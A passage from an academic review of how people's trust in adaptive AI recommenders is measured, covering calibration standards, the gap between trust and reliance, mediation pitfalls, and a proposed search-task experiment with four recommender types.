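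On past speed-dating data, teams in which the person and AI had a medium level of agreement lost 1,215 of 3,390 possible points. The best algorithm would have lost about 120. For colonoscopy diagnoses, where a correct answer earned a point and an incorrect one lost a point, T fell from 2,640 to about 761. Across the datasets, the best algorithms earned about 14 to 51% more than the teams. Henrique and Santos give a gain of 10 to 38% in their summary, which fits a comparison with the AI alone.

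These gains use whichever of three algorithms did best on each dataset, and at least one of the others usually did worse than the teams. In the data on whether defendants would break the terms of their release, the best algorithm may also have reduced T without learning anything about when to trust the AI. Each risk estimate scored 100 points minus its distance from the truth, which was either 0% or 100%. The algorithm's total was the same multiple of 100 in all 100 shuffled runs, which is what it would have scored by predicting no risk for every defendant.

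*Dynamic Trust Calibration* (Henrique, 2026) reports later experiments with 500 live users, who performed significantly better when they could see the algorithm's advice on which opinions to trust. This is evidence that people can use such advice, but better performance doesn't establish that their own trust became better calibrated.

### Whose goals make a recommendation correct

All these scores depend on which recommendations researchers count as correct. Researchers can check a medical diagnosis against a biopsy, but when a recommender learns preferences, they have to choose whose goals to judge its recommendations by, and that choice can completely change the result.

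Suppose the searcher says she gives health a weight of 0.8, while the recommender has learned a weight of 0.6 from her choices. There are 100 buildings, with threat levels spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The recommender advises sending the robot when the threat level is above 67%, but she would rather send it when the level is above 25%. She follows the advice when it fits her stated weight and rejects it otherwise. The table shows three ways of scoring the same advice and choices.

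| Standard | Advice that counts as correct | Correct advice she follows | Incorrect advice she follows | Her final choices that count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her stated weight (0.8) | 58% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| The learned weight (0.6) | 100% | 58% | None is incorrect | 58% |
| Whether the building held a threat | 72% | 69% | 31% | 69% |

The user accepts all the good recommendations and rejects all the bad ones when they are scored against her stated goals. When they are scored against the learned goals, every recommendation is good, and she rejects 42% of them. Her actual outcome is slightly worse than if she had followed every recommendation.

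Stated goals have the advantage that researchers can record them before the recommender has any influence, as Bhat and Shi did with the slider they used to score team performance. But people may not know their priorities in advance, and a slider between health and time doesn't specify how many minutes an injury is worth. Someone could sincerely report a weight of 0.8 and still choose as though it were 0.6.

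With learned goals, people don't have to describe their priorities, and the goals may fit their behaviour better than stated ones. But a recommender that optimises the weights it has learned will nearly always be correct by those weights, however poorly they match the user's priorities. Nearly every rejection then looks like under-reliance. The standard also changes as the recommender learns, so advice that counted as correct at the fifth building may count as incorrect by the fortieth.

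An external outcome doesn't depend on what the user says or what the recommender has inferred. However, scoring against it penalises sensible decisions that turn out badly, and it implicitly weights some goals over others. In the table, sending the robot to an empty building and entering a dangerous one unprotected each count as one mistake. Given the losses in this task, that is equivalent to giving health a weight of two-thirds, which matches neither the user's weight nor the recommender's.

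To judge whether a user's trust serves her own aims, it seems best to start with her stated goals and check them against choices she made without advice. External outcomes make more sense as the standard where everyone agrees on the aim, as with a diagnosis. Researchers could also score the same choices by more than one standard. If a user looks well calibrated by one and badly calibrated by another, the difference may reflect a disagreement about goals rather than a fault in her trust.

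It would help to ask users about their goals again after the task. If the recommender's advice suits the goals a user reports then but not the ones she reported earlier, she may have learned something about herself, or the advice may have changed what she wants. Comparing her with people who did the task without advice would show whether such changes happen anyway.

### Objections to calibration as a goal

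Benk and Sokol argue that calibration is too narrow a measure. Following AI advice is a form of delegation, which is only one way to handle a difficult decision. People can also adopt a rule, take small steps or put the decision off. A hiker at a fork in a foggy trail, for example, could wait for the fog to clear or ask someone more experienced. A calibration score measures whether the decision aid deserved to be followed, but not whether following it was a good strategy.

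They accept calibration as a goal for what they call small-world problems, where the options and possible outcomes are known. But they object that researchers often turn other decisions into such problems by simplifying them until there is a right answer. They want AI to also help people choose a strategy and work out their aims.

One reply is that calibration needs a better formal definition, such as the one Guo and colleagues provide. Benk and Sokol answer that this definition works only once someone has settled the options and payoffs. That seems right, but many recommendations, including most of those in the experiments on adaptive recommenders, concern problems where the options and payoffs are already settled. Even the hiker has to decide whether to believe the aid's estimate of distance, and calibration can be useful for that part of the decision.

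Benk and Sokol's alternative, judging the process instead of the outcome, requires some standard for a good process, which may be as hard to agree on as a correct answer. They also acknowledge that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's decision a success after a head injury, however well the hiker had reasoned.

Another objection is that calibration can't be fine enough. Nalisnick and colleagues studied systems that assign each case to either a person or an AI. To do this well, the system must identify where each performs better, which requires finer calibration as the person becomes more expert. They show that the system can't achieve this calibration when the person relies on information it can't observe. A user's unspoken priorities are such information, so a recommender may be unable to identify which of its suggestions are wrong for her. But this is also a reason to leave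 the final choice to the user, which makes her ability to discriminate between good and bad suggestions even more important.

Berger and colleagues would avoid the problem by not asking people to judge advice. In their "hybrid confirmation tree", a person and an AI answer independently, and if they disagree, a second person decides. They simulated this with past decisions, and in all ten datasets it was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. It needed the second person in 22 to 49% of cases. When people were barely better than chance at the task, it did worse than some forms of AI advice with explanations.

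Asking a second person is a strong alternative for questions with a shared right answer, such as whether a mole is cancerous. It is much less suitable for recommendations that depend on personal priorities. If a searcher and the recommender disagree about how much risk she should accept to save ten minutes, a second searcher can only report what he would do himself.

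## Separating trust from compliance and performance

When a recommender adapts to a user, its advice matches her own choices more often and probably turns out better, and she spends less effort overruling it. Each of these changes can raise a measure of trust or reliance, so a higher score for an adaptive recommender has several possible explanations.

### Agreement without extra influence

A hypothetical user makes 40 choices with a fixed recommender and 40 with an adaptive one, and records each choice before she sees the advice. She always keeps her choice when the advice matches it, and she switches in half of the cases where the advice differs.

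| | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Advice matches her initial choice | 16 | 32 |
| Advice disagrees with it | 24 | 8 |
| She switches to the advice | 12 | 4 |
| Final agreements out of 40 | 28 | 36 |
| Switch fraction | 50% | 50% |

The user agrees with the adaptive recommender much more often than with the fixed one, although she is equally willing to defer to both. The fixed recommender changes three times as many of her choices.

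In general, the share of final choices that agree with the advice is

A = m + (1 − m) × s

where m is the share of initial choices that the advice matches and s is the switch fraction. A researcher who records only A can't work out both m and s. Totals of 28 and 36 would also result if each recommender matched 16 initial choices, and the user switched in 12 of the 24 disagreements with the fixed one and 20 of the 24 with the adaptive one. In that case, she would be much more willing to defer to the adaptive recommender.

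These totals are similar to the averages of about 28 and 36 in Bhat and Shi's 24-person experiment. Their report doesn't describe participants making a choice before seeing the advice, so we can't tell from the counts which of the two explanations is right. However, the suggestion that participants behaved similarly with all three recommenders favours better matching.

Agreement is more informative when everyone uses the same AI. Among people who gave a first answer in Spillner and colleagues' experiment, agreement and switching had a correlation of 0.70. But an adaptive recommender changes the match rate, so agreement is less informative when comparing adaptive and fixed recommenders.

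Recording initial choices doesn't fully solve the problem, because adaptation may also change the kind of case on which the user and the recommender disagree. Suppose the user switches to the recommendation in 80% of close calls and 20% of clear ones. If the fixed recommender's 24 disagreements with her include 12 of each, she switches in 50% of them. Once an adaptive recommender has learned her priorities, it will disagree with her mainly over close calls. If all 8 of its disagreements are close calls, she will switch in about 80% of them. Her switch fraction rises from 50% to about 80%, although she treats each kind of case as before.

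### Better outcomes

Good results can raise trust whether or not the recommender adapts. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of automated driving, describes a feedback loop in which perceived performance influences trust and trust influences reliance. To find out whether people respond to adaptation itself, researchers therefore have to compare recommenders whose advice works equally well.

Equal team performance does not show equal trust, because people can maintain performance by overruling bad advice. Someone who rejects ten poor recommendations may perform well on the mission and still have reason to distrust the recommender. In Bhat and Shi's experiments, the trust slider appeared after each search, along with the recommendation, the participant's choice, the time taken and whether there had been a threat. This information helped participants judge the advice, but it also tied each rating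 closely to the latest outcome.

Advice quality can affect trust and reliance differently. Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed experiments that varied the reliability of automation in *The relationship of trust and dependence*. As reliability increased, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence, their term for using the automation or acting on its advice. A researcher who inferred reliance from trust in those experiments would have overestimated the change in behaviour.

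Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, found nearly the opposite. Eighty people judged whether images were mostly blue or mostly orange, saw an automated aid's answer, and then gave a final answer. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for half the participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the other half. How often participants changed their answers after seeing the aid's followed its reliability, moving in different directions in the two groups (p < 0.001 for the interaction), though neither group's trend was significant on its own. Their trust ratings, collected every ten trials, did not change detectably.

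Holland and colleagues suspect that participants lacked the feedback to judge how well they were doing. That would explain the flat trust ratings, but it makes the change in switching harder to explain. The kind of disagreements participants faced may have changed. An aid that is always right disagrees with people only when their first answer is wrong, and they were probably unsure of many of those answers. An aid that is right half the time also disagrees with many correct answers that people are confident in. People could therefore switch more often with the better aid without trusting it more.

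### Going along without trust

Workload and lack of time, both on Lee and See's list, can change reliance without changing trust. Patton's (2023) dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, adds a lack of alternatives, citing earlier work. In one experiment Patton describes, people looked at an automated task less as their workload increased, even though they trusted the automation less. A researcher who treated this as a sign of trust would have wrongly concluded that trust had increased.

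Hard tasks can have a similar effect. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people may depend more on automation because they find a task hard, even when they could judge better alone. But the automation may also make more visible errors on hard tasks, which lowers trust and discourages people from depending on it. Reliance could rise or fall depending on which reaction is stronger.

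*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports interviews with students who expected AI to make things up, reason shallowly and get mathematics wrong, yet relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts more, but social barriers discouraged them from turning to them. Similarly, *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) cites a cross-cultural study of moral advice in which people said they trusted AI advisers less than human ones, but changed their judgements about as much after hearing from either.

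Compliance could make an adaptive recommender look better or worse than it is. People who dislike arguing with a machine may accept a fixed recommender's unsuitable advice out of fatigue, which would hide some of the benefit of adapting. Bhat and Shi's participants did report a higher workload with the fixed strategies in the 24-person experiment. But someone who finds an adaptive recommender convenient may stop checking its advice without forming much of an opinion about whether it deserves trust.

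Experiments can also hide distrust by giving people no way to decline. In Park and colleagues' study, 121 people chose between three AI advisers for various tasks, with the option of refusing all three. They refused all three in 12% of choices about which adviser to consult, and in 38% of choices about which adviser to let act for them. If the researchers had required people to pick an adviser, these refusals would have looked like preferences.

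### How closely trust and reliance are related

These distinctions matter in practice partly because people who trust automation more don't necessarily depend on it more. Patton and Wickens found that the average correlation between trust and reliance across people was quite low.

Patton's dissertation contains an earlier review of the same question, with 25 correlations between reported trust and dependence. They ranged from −0.23 to 0.71 and averaged 0.15 (the discussion gives 0.13). At 0.15, differences in trust account for only about 2% of the variation in dependence. The highest correlation came from six people, and several others came from the same participants, so the range partly reflects small samples.

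Noisy measurement also lowers these figures. The expected relationship is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of trust measure × reliability of dependence measure)

Reliability here means how consistently a measure distinguishes between people, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the trust questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 and the dependence measure has a reliability of 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.15 implies a true correlation of about 0.24. That is still too low for researchers to substitute one measure for the other.

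Patton suggests that how much people watch the automation may be a better behavioural measure of trust, because people with more trust looked at it less (average r = −0.31). The idea is promising, but the average comes from only three correlations in two studies, with 35 and 6 participants, and excludes a study in which people had to request extra information.

More recent experiments with AI advice have found somewhat higher correlations, including 0.25 in Spillner and colleagues' experiment. Participants in that experiment who knew little about the subject reported less trust in the AI than others did, but relied on it about as much.

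*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, reports an overall correlation of 0.425 between trust and following the AI's advice. But within each of the three explanation conditions, the correlation was negative (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35, the second not significant). This can happen when one version of a system makes users both trust the AI more and follow its advice more often. Combining the versions can then produce a positive correlation, even if the more trusting users of each version follow the advice less.

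Combining results from adaptive and fixed recommenders can also make trust and agreement look related when they aren't. Given the averages and spreads Bhat and Shi report for their 24-person experiment, combining the results for the non-learner and the adaptive learner would produce a correlation of about 0.32 even if trust and agreement were unrelated with each recommender. Researchers should therefore report the correlation separately for each recommender.

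Self-confidence may be another reason the correlation is low. In Patton's first experiment, a simulated warehouse task, people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in themselves. A recommender that keeps confirming a user's choices could raise both her trust in it and her self-confidence, without making her more willing to give up her own answer.

### Trust measured after the choice

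Researchers often want to show that adaptation increases reliance *by* increasing trust. The usual method is mediation analysis, which estimates

indirect effect = a × b

where a is the effect of adaptation on trust, and b is the change in reliance that goes with one extra point of trust among people using the same recommender. For example, if adaptation raises trust by 20 points and each point goes with 0.1 more agreements, the analysis attributes two extra agreements to trust.

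This interpretation assumes that trust influenced the agreements. If researchers ask about trust only after the task, agreement may have influenced trust instead. Some users will have agreed with the recommender often because its advice matched their tastes, and they may have trusted it more as a result. Researchers would still attribute two agreements to trust, when the true number might be zero.

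In Yazan and colleagues' flood-barrier experiment, people who trusted the assistant's competence more were more likely to switch their decision (standardised coefficient 0.209, p = 0.040). The estimated indirect effects of tailoring and warmth through trust were close to zero. Because participants rated their trust after deciding, Yazan and colleagues treat these results as statistical associations that don't establish trust as the mechanism.

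Repeated ratings partly solve this problem. In the search task, researchers could use the trust rating from one building to predict whether the participant accepts the advice at the next. Trust is then measured before the decision, but a third factor could still affect both. A tired searcher might give lower ratings and also accept more advice, which would make trust look less influential than it is. To show that trust itself changes reliance, researchers would need to change trust while keeping the advice the same, for example by randomly choosing which participants learn about the recommender's true record in another town.

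### An experiment that could separate them

A better experiment could use the same search task with four recommenders. Before the mission, every participant would search practice buildings without advice, so that researchers could estimate from these choices how much weight each person gives to health and to time.

| Recommender | How it sets its weights |
|---|---|
| Poorly matched, fixed | Uses weights that suit few participants |
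| Well matched, fixed | Uses the participant's own weights from the practice buildings, and never changes them |
| Adaptive | Starts without knowledge of the participant and learns during the mission |
| Changing without learning | Changes its weights as often and as much as the adaptive one, but at random around the participant's own |

The last three recommenders should be equally accurate. If the adaptive recommender's advice suits participants at 32 of 40 buildings, the researchers would adjust the other two to reach the same total. They would also choose the sequence of threats so that following the advice would benefit participants equally often with all three. Each participant should use only one recommender, so that experience with one can't affect ratings of another.

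At every building, one group of participants would choose, rate their confidence, see the advice and choose again. A second group would see the advice before choosing, to check whether asking for a first choice alters the results. A third group would get no advice.

Eight of the 40 buildings would be planted cases, the same for everyone, and all four recommenders would give identical advice on them. In these cases, the option a participant would normally prefer is worse by her own weights. For example, the drone's scan might suggest an empty building while a report she can open describes gunmen inside. At four of these buildings, the recommender would advise the better option, which tests whether she will give up her first choice for good advice. At the other four, it would recommend the option she prefers, which tests whether she notices that the advice is wrong even though it agrees with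 her. The group without advice would show how many people spot the problem on their own.

The planted cases are identical across recommenders, so the mix of close and clear calls can't explain a difference between recommenders in how often participants switch. Participants should rate their trust just before some of these buildings, so that the rating comes before the choice it is meant to explain. To detect compliance, researchers could randomly impose a tight time limit at some buildings and let participants ignore the advice without having to reject it explicitly.

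The experiment would need about 145 people per recommender to detect a ten-point difference in switching rates between two recommenders with 80% power. This assumes that participants switch on average at half of the four planted buildings with good advice, and that their underlying willingness to switch has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The adaptive recommender gets more agreement than the poorly matched one, but no more trust or switching at planted buildings | It matches more choices without gaining trust or influence |
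| The adaptive and well-matched fixed recommenders gain equal trust, and more than the poorly matched one | Suitable advice raises trust, and learning adds little |
| The adaptive recommender gains more trust than the well-matched fixed one | People value being learned from, or value seeing the advice improve |
| The changing recommender gains less trust than the well-matched fixed one | Unpredictable advice lowers trust even when its overall quality is the same |
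| Trust rises, but switching at planted buildings does not | The user's attitude has changed without affecting these choices |
| Switching rises, but trust does not | Something other than trust, such as time pressure or convenience, has increased reliance |
| People accept more good advice and also more bad endorsements | Reliance has increased without better discrimination |

If users trusted the adaptive and well-matched fixed recommenders equally, but rated their trust in the one that changed without learning eight points lower, learning might be offsetting the loss of trust caused by frequent changes. Comparing only the adaptive and fixed recommenders would not reveal this effect.

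Bhat and Shi's 30-person experiment came fairly close to including a well-matched fixed recommender, but its informed prior fitted the average student rather than each participant. The experiment also had no recommender that changed without learning.

### What the experiment could not show

The recommender can influence even the choices a participant makes before seeing its advice. By the thirtieth building, she may have learned its priorities, so her first choices will match its advice. The group without advice would show how much people's choices drift on average, but not which of one person's choices the recommender had shaped.

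An adaptive recommender would also make most of its mistakes early, while a fixed one with the same total would spread them over the mission. Making the fixed recommender improve over time would remove this difference, but participants might then reasonably think it was learning. So if people trusted the adaptive recommender more, the experiment couldn't fully separate the effect of learning from the effect of making fewer mistakes late in the mission.

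It also wouldn't show whether people wanted a recommender to agree with their conclusions or with their reasons. Park and colleagues asked participants which adviser they would consult about everyday dilemmas. The most popular, with 40% of choices, reasoned from the participant's own values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. The search task can't test this preference because it gives participants advice without reasons. It also leaves every final decision to the participant, and the rise in refusals from 12% to 38% suggests that people who are happy to take a recommender's advice may still not want it to act for them.
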